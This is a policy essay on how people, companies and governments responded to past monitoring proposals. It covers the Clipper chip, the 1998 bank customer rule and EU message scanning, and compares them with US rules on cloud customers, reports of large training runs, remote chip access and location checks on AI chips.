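Search engine use in 2013 suggests that few people would switch to running models at home to avoid monitoring. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, grew after the Snowden leaks, but its traffic at the end of the year was only 0.4 percent of Google's. The number of daily users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, rose from under 1 million to more than 5 million and then settled at 2 to 3 million. Marthews and Tucker mention this as a possible response to the leaks, but the Tor Project attributed the spike mainly to a botnet, a network of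 infected computers. Running a capable model at home takes more effort than changing search engines, so the people who do it are likely to be unusually skilled or determined to avoid monitoring.

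## Earlier proposals: encryption keys, bank customers and private messages

Most people do little to avoid existing monitoring, but proposals for new monitoring can still fail. In the 1990s, an American plan to give police a way into encrypted phone calls failed, as did a proposed rule that would have made banks study their customers' habits. Congress did later require banks to check customers' identities. The European Union has been arguing since 2022 over whether companies may scan private messages for evidence of child abuse. In these disputes, the support people stated in polls often differed from what was politically feasible.

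### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a processor that would encrypt phone calls but leave the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key from the factory. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each keep half of that key and give their halves to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap.

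At the start of a call, the chips at both ends set up a temporary key for that call. Each chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its own secret key and sent it with its serial number in a short block of data called the law enforcement access field. Investigators who had recorded the call could work out the serial number, ask the agencies for the two halves of that chip's secret key, and decrypt the conversation.

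On the American television program MacNeil/Lehrer, an official named McNulty promised that neither a rogue police agency nor a hostile outsider could exploit the stored keys. Senator Patrick Leahy was less comfortable. In testimony from May 1994, archived by Elon University, he said that in exchange for the chip's security, two federal agencies would hold the keys before anyone had issued a wiretap order. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the key between them protected people less than it seemed to.

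Opposition to Clipper was broad. Information Week's *The Data Security Furor* (1994) reported that the plan infuriated everyone from Wall Street's computer managers to "Internet cyberpunks". Godwin (1994), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, circulated a newspaper report that Apple, IBM and Microsoft were against it. The companies thought customers would not trust secret encryption built by the government, and they worried that it would hurt their exports. Huffman (2008), in *Quote of the day*, reprints a list of other objections from Time magazine, including that criminals wouldn't use phones containing the government's chip. Privacy advocates asked people to send the president a message with the words "I oppose Clipper".

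Time (1994) also reported a poll of 1,000 Americans that Yankelovich Partners had conducted for the magazine and CNN. Two-thirds said the privacy of phone calls was more important than the police's ability to wiretap. When told about the Clipper chip, 80 percent opposed it. The first figure is probably more reliable, because few Americans had heard of key escrow and their answers to the second question must have depended on how the interviewer explained it. The chip could have been described as a tool against drug gangs or as a government key to everyone's telephone.

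Polls on encryption are also easy to misreport. A week after the attacks of September 2001, the journalist Declan McCullagh shared a poll under the heading that a majority of Americans wanted anti-encryption laws. He then had to publish a correction from the pollster in *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question* (McCullagh, 2001), because the summary he had relied on left out the full question.

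A technical flaw became known a few months after the Time/CNN poll. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access field passed a check, which was supposed to stop users from removing or faking the field. But Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that the check relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A computer trying random fields would therefore find one that passed in less than an hour on average. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police would find only nonsense in the access field.

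This flaw let a careful criminal use the government's own encryption and stay hidden, which undercut the main reason for having the chip. It did not expose law-abiding callers.

Other factors besides the flaw and the poll helped end the plan. The government had adopted the chip only as a voluntary standard, free encryption software was already available, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. By 1996 officials had abandoned the chip and moved on to other schemes for storing keys. The episode shows that people won't choose a monitored product when they have a good alternative, but not whether Congress would have passed a law that took the alternative away.

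### Bank customers

On December 7, 1998, four American bank regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), it would have required banks to do five things:

1. Identify their customers, both when they opened accounts and when they later did business.
2. Know the source of each customer's money.
3. Determine the customer's "normal and expected transactions".
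4. Spot transactions that didn't fit.
5. Report anything suspicious.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the four regulators, had received 254,394 comments by the time the comment period ended on March 8, 1999. The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), the notice that withdrew the rule, reports 105 in favor, about one in 2,400. Most of the comments came from private citizens who called the proposal an invasion of privacy. The Federal Reserve (1999) received about 17,000 more, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1999) received more than 16,000, "virtually all" of them hostile. Some people may have written to more than one agency.

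People who don't mind a rule rarely write to a bank regulator about it, so the number of comments is poor evidence of what share of Americans opposed this one. It does show that a very large number of people cared enough to write about a subject that seldom interests anyone outside banking.

The central complaint in the comments was accurate, because banks would have had to build a profile of each customer's ordinary finances and watch for departures from it. *Process is Everything*, an account in the trade publication BankersOnline, says that many of the comments rested on mistaken information, which may be true.

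The banks opposed the rule, as their customers did. They told the FDIC that it would be expensive, especially for small banks, and would duplicate what they already did. They also expected to lose business to financial companies that the rule did not cover. Regulators can more easily dismiss a mass of angry letters when the industry supports a rule, but no influential group supported this one. All four agencies withdrew it in March 1999.

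Two and a half years later, section 326 of the Patriot Act required banks to identify their customers after all, though the rule was much narrower than the earlier proposal.

| | Proposed rule, December 1998 | Section 326, October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | When opening an account and in later business | When opening an account |
| Ask where the money comes from | Yes | No |
| Establish normal transactions and watch for others | Yes | No |
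| Compare names with government lists of suspected terrorists | Not among the five duties | Yes |
| Who has to comply | Banks and savings associations | Financial institutions of many kinds, including brokers |
| Who adopted it | Regulators, whose authority commenters disputed | Congress |

The later rule removed the most intrusive duties. It also covered brokers and others, which met the banks' complaint about unfair competition. Because it was a statute, nobody could say that the regulators had exceeded their powers.

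The circumstances had changed at least as much. In 1998, the stated purpose was to stop money laundering, a crime whose victims are hard to picture. In October 2001, it was to find terrorists, and some of the September attackers had held American bank accounts while preparing the attacks. Congress also put the requirement into a long bill, which passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, so members never had to vote on it separately.

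Since the rule and the circumstances changed together, we can't measure how much each contributed. A plain identity check might have been accepted in 1999, because most of the anger was about surveillance of transactions and many banks asked for identification anyway. But the more intrusive duties also returned in 2016, when the Treasury adopted a rule requiring banks to understand the purpose of each customer's account, build a risk profile and monitor the account continuously. That rule drew far less protest than the 1999 proposal. By then customers had been showing identification for more than a decade, and the new duties were added to a system they were used to.

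### Private messages in Europe

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that opponents soon named "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, a provider of messaging or hosting services would first have to assess and reduce the risk of offenders using its service. If that was not enough, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would require the provider to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months, or for grooming (adults approaching children for sexual purposes) for up to 12 months.

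The proposal covered services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. To scan those messages, software on the user's phone would have to examine them before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. Clipper would have let police listen to people they had legal authority to wiretap, whereas a detection order could lead a company to search the messages of users whom nobody suspected.

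Child protection groups backed the proposal. Eurochild, a network of such groups, argued that limiting orders to individual suspects or leaving out private messages would let offenders operate unseen. Digital rights groups, data protection authorities and lawyers' associations opposed mass scanning. The opponents' first big win came in November 2023, when the European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version. In October 2025 the Danish government, which was chairing the Council of member states, dropped compulsory detection orders.

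Only voluntary scanning remained, which Google, Meta, Microsoft and a few others already do under a temporary exception to European privacy law. The Council and Parliament then took positions that look almost reversed. Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council wanted to let companies scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to compel them to scan suspects. Parliament also insisted on a judge's approval and on searching only for images that investigators already know, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court.

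The temporary exception was renewed even though more members of Parliament voted to reject it than to keep it. Parliament had refused in March 2026 to extend it unchanged, and it expired on April 3. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026) reports that on July 9, 314 members voted to reject the Council's new version and 276 voted against rejecting it. Rejection at that stage required 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members, so the motion failed. Parliament did get encrypted messages excluded, including from scans on the phone before encryption. Scanning other messages became lawful again in late July, and the exception now runs until April 2028.

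Negotiators hoped to finish the permanent law on December 8, 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarizes a leaked German diplomatic cable from November. According to the cable, at least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to scan for known images, new images and grooming, while others wanted a narrower scope. Six days before the target date, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the main points were still open and that Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could bring back client-side scanning.

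### Opposite majorities on message scanning

Both sides had polls to cite. Breyer's *Poll* presents a YouGov survey that he commissioned as a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, while the EU was negotiating the temporary exception it adopted in 2021. His *#ChatControl survey* (2023) adds a poll of teenagers. The European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023) reports a survey that Ipsos conducted for the Commission, which had proposed the law. The child rights organization ECPAT publicized another survey, and ECPAT and NSPCC (2023) describe its method.

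| Who commissioned it | Sample | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breyer | 10,265 people in 10 countries | Automatic searching of every citizen's personal messages for presumed suspicious content | 72% against, 18% for |
| Breyer | Over 8,000 people aged 13 to 17 in 13 countries | Internet providers scanning personal messages for suspect content | 66% against |
| European Commission | 26,270 adults in 27 countries | Providers detecting abuse material and grooming in messages, if a platform poses a significant risk | 87% for |
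| ECPAT and NSPCC | 25,151 adults in 16 countries | Detecting and removing abuse material and grooming on encrypted platforms | Over 70% for |

Differences between the samples can't explain such a reversal. Among people aged 18 to 24, 73 percent opposed scanning in Breyer's first poll, while 78 percent supported detection in the Commission's. Even in Latvia, where the Commission's survey found the least support, 79 percent were in favor. Opinion may have shifted somewhat in the two years between the polls, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

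The polls' wording differed in almost every respect that could matter. Breyer's respondents were thinking about their own messages, and Breyer says in *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control* that they had also learned beforehand of the high risk of false alarms. The Commission's respondents were thinking about a platform with a known problem and about software that finds abuse, with no hint that it might find anything else. Nobody assigned the wordings at random, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from mentioning false alarms and how much from mentioning everyone's messages.

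Both descriptions can be true of the same software. Suppose a company scans 1 billion messages, of which 10,000 contain abuse material. The software finds 9,000 of these and wrongly flags only one in every 25,000 innocent messages, which comes to about 40,000. The share of flagged messages that are innocent is then

40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 9,000) ≈ 82 percent

These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Breyer's claim that up to 80 percent of the private messages and photos that machines report are irrelevant to the police. The software can almost never flag an innocent message and still make mostly false accusations, so supporters can cite the first fact and opponents the second.

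Question wording also affected answers within the Commission's survey. When respondents could choose between voluntary action by companies and legal obligations in certain circumstances, 55 percent chose obligations and 41 percent chose voluntary action. A later question asked about the proposed law itself, after a warning that without it all detection in "online exchanges" would become illegal, and 78 percent were in favor. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the options differed, but a legislator relying on the second would overestimate the demand for legal obligations.

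Martin Höpner of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies criticized the survey for asking only "sunshine questions", whose answers were bound to help the Commission. For example, he noted that hardly anyone would agree that exchanges of abuse images should go undetected. He has a point, but the Commission told respondents that the tools might interfere with privacy. It also explained what end-to-end encryption was, and 83 percent then supported detection in encrypted messages too. Breyer's poll was slanted the other way. A fairer question would have mentioned both the children scanning might help and the innocent people it would flag.

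Large majorities for scanning may not have settled the matter because legislators are likely to hear more from people willing to protest than from supporters. *Chat Control 2.0* (2026), a poll by the media research center CEDMO, found that six in ten Europeans thought the law would improve online safety, while a fifth were willing to protest against it.

### Comparison with AI compute

The three proposals differed in whom they covered and what they revealed.

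| | Clipper chip | 1998 bank rule | EU message scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Anyone with a Clipper phone, though police need authority to listen | Every bank customer | All users of a service that scans, or only suspects in Parliament's version |
| Whether anyone examines content | Police can hear the call | No, but payments reveal a good deal about a person's life | Software does, and sometimes staff |
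| Who holds the data | Two government agencies hold the keys | The bank, which reports suspicions | The company, which reports suspicions |
| Main opponents | Computer companies and privacy groups | Hundreds of thousands of individuals, and the banks | Privacy groups, lawyers and much of Parliament |

Location checks on AI chips resemble Clipper because a government wants manufacturers to build something into their hardware that many buyers don't want. In both cases the manufacturers worry about foreign sales, and Nvidia has used Clipper as a warning in arguing against back doors. The flaw that Blaze found is also relevant, since a location check that a skilled owner can fool will mostly constrain honest owners. But a location check would be easier to defend on privacy grounds, because it reveals where a machine is, while Clipper opened private conversations to the police. A compulsory check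 would also be harder to avoid, because a company that needs the best AI chips has few alternatives, while buyers could ignore Clipper and install free software.

The bank rule is the nearest precedent for customer identification in the cloud. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, compute providers would report high-risk customers much as banks would have reported unusual transactions. The bank rule would have affected nearly every American adult, but a duty that applied only to customers renting thousands of chips would affect too few of them to produce a quarter of a million letters. Opposition would come mainly from cloud companies and their larger clients, who can afford lobbyists and don't need a popular movement. If lower thresholds brought in students and small firms, opposition would start to resemble that of 1999.

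Of these proposals, message scanning is the most similar to monitoring what people type to chatbots. In both cases, companies scan under their own policies before any law requires it, and a small error rate can still produce many false accusations. But much message scanning matches pictures against a database of images that investigators have already confirmed show child sexual abuse. Nobody has such a database of dangerous questions, and most alarming things that people type to a chatbot are legal. Software that monitors chatbots therefore has to judge what the user means, as does software that looks for grooming in messages. Parliament's negotiators and several governments want to leave grooming out of message scanning.

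European opponents of scanning could also ask legislators not to weaken encryption, a specific protection that millions of people already used. Chatbot users rarely have an equivalent, because the company's computers normally have to process their messages in readable form to answer them.

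## US rules on cloud customers and large training runs

The United States has tried twice to find out which foreign companies rent large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the proposal stalled. In November 2026 the department introduced a narrower rule that relies on checks by data centers overseas. Developers also had to report their largest training runs under a requirement that began under President Biden in October 2023 and ended when President Trump returned to office.

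### What providers would check

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed checks that would begin only when a customer's usage approached the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. The provider would convert the chip-hours on the customer's bills into operations and keep a running total. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer near the threshold could afford to comply.

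The customer would give the cloud provider proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors. The provider would also record the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it). The customer would describe the purpose of the work in general terms, and the provider would look for usage that didn't match, such as a pattern typical of training from a company that had said it would only run finished models.

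The provider would report a customer that appeared on a sanctions list or showed other signs of high risk. Some of those signs are weak evidence of wrongdoing, such as unclear funding or a senior manager's affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern". Another is a request for far more compute than the leading models need, which an ambitious American company might also make. Egan and Heim are right that the provider would not need the customer's code or data, but it could still report a company to the government partly because of where a senior manager used to work.

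Customers might also split a large project into pieces below the threshold. Banks have had this problem since they began reporting transactions above $10,000 a day, because some customers made several smaller ones instead. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to catch a developer who divided a training run among several providers. Egan and Heim want them to share this information while preserving privacy.

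### The Commerce Department's proposal

The US government's effort to identify cloud customers began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. It followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. The order relied on a declared national emergency over cyberattacks and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency.

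Work on the rule stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI revived it and added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models. The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024.

Under the proposal, each provider would have to run a program to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to identify their beneficial owners. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model with abilities useful for hacking would also have to report the training run, including the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices and past breaches. In some cases the department could then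 order the provider to close the account.

Only the second part concerned large AI models. The identification program had no minimum amount of compute and covered free trials, so it was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme.

The proposal would have affected Americans because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking. It exempted an account from its other requirements once the provider had verified that the customer and all beneficial owners were American. The department said providers could adapt their methods to the risk, so some might have checked only a billing address. But it did not say what evidence would be enough, and a violation could bring a civil fine of up to $250,000, so a cautious provider would probably have asked every customer for identification.

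### Who objected, and why

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association made up mostly of small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objected on consumers' behalf in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024). The table groups their objections.

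| Objection | Internet Infrastructure Coalition, for firms | Consumer Choice Center, for consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Law-abiding users have good reasons not to give their names, especially under repressive governments | Hackers could steal the records, and reporting customers without a court order violates the Fourth Amendment |
| Cost | A small provider could need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million | The official estimate leaves out the cost of Americans abandoning domestic services |
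| Breadth | The definition could cover blogs and family photo storage | Practically any cloud service would be covered |
| Lost customers | Users would move to foreign competitors that ask for less | Most Americans would stop using domestic services |

The two groups agreed on much, but the consumer group complained mainly about privacy, while the firms wrote at least as much about cost and unclear definitions as about privacy. Neither comment measures public opinion. The consumer group's prediction that most Americans would leave domestic services is hard to believe, because people readily accept monitoring when avoiding it takes effort.

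The dispute over cost was largely a dispute over breadth. The department assumed that each identity check would cost $39 and that each provider would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year to check. Its lowest estimate was that the rule would cover 25 providers. The coalition pointed to a census category of more than 17,000 businesses that fit the definition. Even at the department's own price, the cost of the checks could range from

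25 providers × 100 accounts × $39 ≈ $98,000 a year

to

17,000 providers × 1,000 accounts × $39 ≈ $663 million a year

The coalition also cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Those reviews took a month or more, so they are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who wants to start a blog. The stronger objection is to the number of businesses covered, and applying the rules only above a minimum amount of compute would have addressed most of it.

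On training runs, the coalition complained that providers can't see what their customers compute, let alone judge whether a model might be useful to hackers. Egan and Heim think providers can tell fairly well whether a large customer is training a model from the number of chips, how they are connected and the hours of use. Both can be right, because usage patterns may show that someone is training a large model but not what the model will be able to do. The department planned to publish a technical definition later. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have excluded nearly everyone.

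A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American cloud services, because attackers could use stolen identities or providers abroad. This is a serious objection to the part of the rule meant for hackers, but it applies less to a company training a very large model, because the company needs thousands of chips for weeks and can't easily pass for a series of unrelated customers.

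Some companies wanted more identification. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had called for "know your customer" checks on AI compute in 2023. The Motion Picture Association had argued in 2022, before the proposal covered AI, that the definition should include web hosting and domain registration. Film studios have an interest in knowing who runs pirate websites, so a customer register created to catch foreign hackers would have had others wanting to use it from the start, which is how function creep often begins.

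Foreign governments also had concerns. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans put privacy and trade secrets at risk and could strengthen American dominance by slowing other countries' AI development. European companies would have had to give the US government details of their training runs through an American supplier, at a time when many Europeans still remembered the Snowden leaks.

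### Reports from developers

Executive Order 14110 also required companies training the largest models to report directly to the government. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information for national defense. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. They also had to report the existence and location of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

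The rule on large training runs affected far fewer people than the cloud proposal and did not require anyone to check a customer's identity. Critics mainly objected to the use of presidential power, arguing that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies and that Biden was using it to regulate software without new legislation. The Republican platform of July 2024 called the whole executive order dangerous and promised to repeal it, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

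In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring the reports every quarter. On January 20, 2025, before the bureau had finished that rule, Trump revoked the executive order that had created the reporting duty. Although the duty was narrow, it ended because it was part of an order that the Republican Party had promised to abolish.

The department also issued no final version of the cloud proposal before Biden left office, and none is known to have followed. Allison and Triolo had expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop it. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for reports on foreign AI training but left Trump's own order on customer identification in place. The change of president therefore can't fully explain why the identification program stalled. The objections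 may have contributed, or the new administration may have preferred to work through export controls.

### Chinese companies and overseas data centers

Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips but let them rent the same chips from data centers in other countries. By July 2023, members of Congress had proposed closing this gap. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access, while a seller cannot recall a chip. They feared that a ban would push those customers toward suppliers the United States could not monitor.

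The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given close allies nearly free access to chips and capped the total computing power that dozens of other countries could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel and Poland among the capped countries. A company certified by the Bureau could have received a much larger allowance.

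The rule that replaced it targets customers instead of whole countries, though it also adds license requirements for several destinations. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center abroad that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the Bureau will consider license applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

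The Bureau enforces the rule through the chip supplier, which has to find out about the data center's customers. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data center checks who owns and controls those customers. If the data center refuses to provide this information, the Bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries that train or provide models for restricted companies. A data center in Malaysia might therefore have to ask a Dutch customer who its clients are.

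As in the 2024 proposal, finding one group of customers requires checking others, but small customers matter much less here. Someone who rents eight chips is far below the limit, although a data center may still have to check that several small accounts don't belong to one company. Few of the people who objected to showing identification to start a blog would notice this rule.

The limit also leaves room for evasion because it applies separately to each data center, or to each group of data centers that share computing work. A Chinese company could stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers. If the company linked them to train one model, their capacity would count together. But at the speed assumed earlier, 700 chips in a single data center can perform nearly 9 × 10^24 operations in a year, enough for a substantial training run.

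Because the rule works through exports, it does not cover chips that remain in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting from a data center in Virginia, but the new rule does not. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to control remote use of restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Under the Remote Access Security Act, the department would decide whether to restrict remote access and could change its rules fairly easily, whereas only Congress could lift the ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

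The November rule took effect three days after the Bureau released it, and the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Companies therefore have to comply while they can still object, whereas in 2024 they could object before they had to do anything. Politics also contributed to the rule's release, which came during a scandal over Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. The scandal probably did not create the rule, though, since lawyers at National Law Review called it "long-awaited".

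### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring back federal oversight of large training runs in the US. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

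The bill's duties fall on developers, not on the cloud companies that rent them chips. A developer would have to recognize that the law applied to it, and a dishonest one could stay silent. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would notice the customer's usage, but it would also have to tell the government about customers. The bill avoids this disclosure, but makes it less certain that developers covered by the law will be identified.

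The main dispute over the bill has been how far it should limit state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most capable models, and the original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties of the same kind. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that this version would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him after Democrats take control of the House in January.

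The summer's hacking incidents did not lead Congress to pass the bill quickly. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who supported the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, and at the start of December Trahan was still rewriting the text. Privacy seems to have played little part in the delay, which is unsurprising because the bill would affect only a handful of companies.

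### Whether foreign targets make monitoring easier

The US record doesn't clearly show monitoring aimed at foreigners advancing while general monitoring stalled. That pattern would make sense, because foreign companies can't vote in American elections and most Americans in an earlier poll wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing.

| Measure | Main target | Position in early December 2026 |
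|---|---|---|
| Cloud identification proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers, though Americans would also have had to prove who they were | No known final version |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Chip buyers in most countries, including friendly ones | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Companies at least half owned by firms on US restricted lists | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
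| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Large customers from China and other restricted countries | In force, with comments still open |
| Training-run reports, 2023 | The largest AI developers | Ended in January 2025 |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The largest AI developers | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | The largest AI developers | Still in a House committee |

Three of the four measures aimed at foreigners ran into trouble, while three states passed laws aimed at American developers. The number of people and companies affected seems to matter more than their nationality. The 2024 proposal would have affected ordinary Americans and thousands of small businesses, and the Diffusion Rule affected friendly countries and the American firms that sell to them. The remote-access rule and the state laws are narrower. California's law, for example, applies only to models trained with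 more than 10^26 operations, and it places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

It also helps when the companies concerned cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. A company that already tests its models and writes risk plans may lose little from a law that makes its competitors do the same. A small hosting company, by contrast, had nothing to gain from collecting passport scans.

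Seven measures are too few to separate these explanations, especially since they came under two very different presidents. The government also has stronger legal powers over foreigners. The Bureau could adopt the remote-access rule under existing export law, while a lasting federal duty on American developers probably needs an act of Congress. Even in Congress, limits on foreign access seem to be moving faster than rules for American developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted that members might restrict chip exports before the end of the year, but treated safety rules for developers as business for the next Congress.

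Other governments can bargain over US measures against foreign companies, a weakness that domestic measures lack. The Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on certain US lists. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that the Treasury secretary announced the rule's suspension as part of trade negotiations with China. The suspension applied to companies from every country. China could ask for a similar suspension of the remote-access rule in later talks, and the administration could grant it without a vote in Congress.

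## Location checks on exported AI chips

Export rules can limit who buys or rents an AI chip, but officials can enforce them only if they know where the chip goes after the sale. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check. The bill has support from people who agree on little else, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Washington Examiner's conservative editors, who endorsed it in *Pass the Chip Security Act*. By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law.

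### What the bill would require

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the bill in the House, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether anyone has diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to another country the department names. The amendment lists three mechanisms and lets the department approve others.

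| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone visits the approved site from time to time and counts the chips | Misses what happens between visits, and an owner may refuse entry |
| Attestation | An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping |
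| Ping | A server sends the chip a signal and times the answer | Needs a network connection |

The department could require different mechanisms in different regions, and could make companies report any chip whose location they fail to confirm. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the registry Sastry and colleagues outlined. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

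The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out the act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people can't inspect data centers around the world, so most of the checking would fall to the companies.

The amendment also includes an assurance, often quoted by supporters, that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to the hardware. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls this a prohibition. The assurance is weaker than a prohibition because the department may still be able to require these measures under its other powers over exports, which the amendment preserves.

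### How a ping locates a chip

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message sets a limit on how far away it can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which in outline works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, for example a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
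3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the answer took.

The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). The chip is probably less than 1,000 km away, because light moves through fiber-optic cable at about two-thirds of that speed and cables seldom run straight. Hainan, the island at the southern end of China, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland.

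Location checks are harder in Vietnam because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A server there would have to answer a ping within about one millisecond for the check to rule out China. The Action Fund says that pings can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). Guaranteeing that from a single measurement would require an answer in little more than half a millisecond, and ordinary network equipment alone can add that much delay. The precision will depend on having landmark servers close to the chips.

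A slow response is weak evidence of where a chip is. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 km away or in the next street on a congested network. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' worry that smugglers could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays. These tricks all add time, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. They would mainly defeat a system that treats delays as exact distances. Extracting a chip's secret key would be a more serious threat, because another machine near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place.

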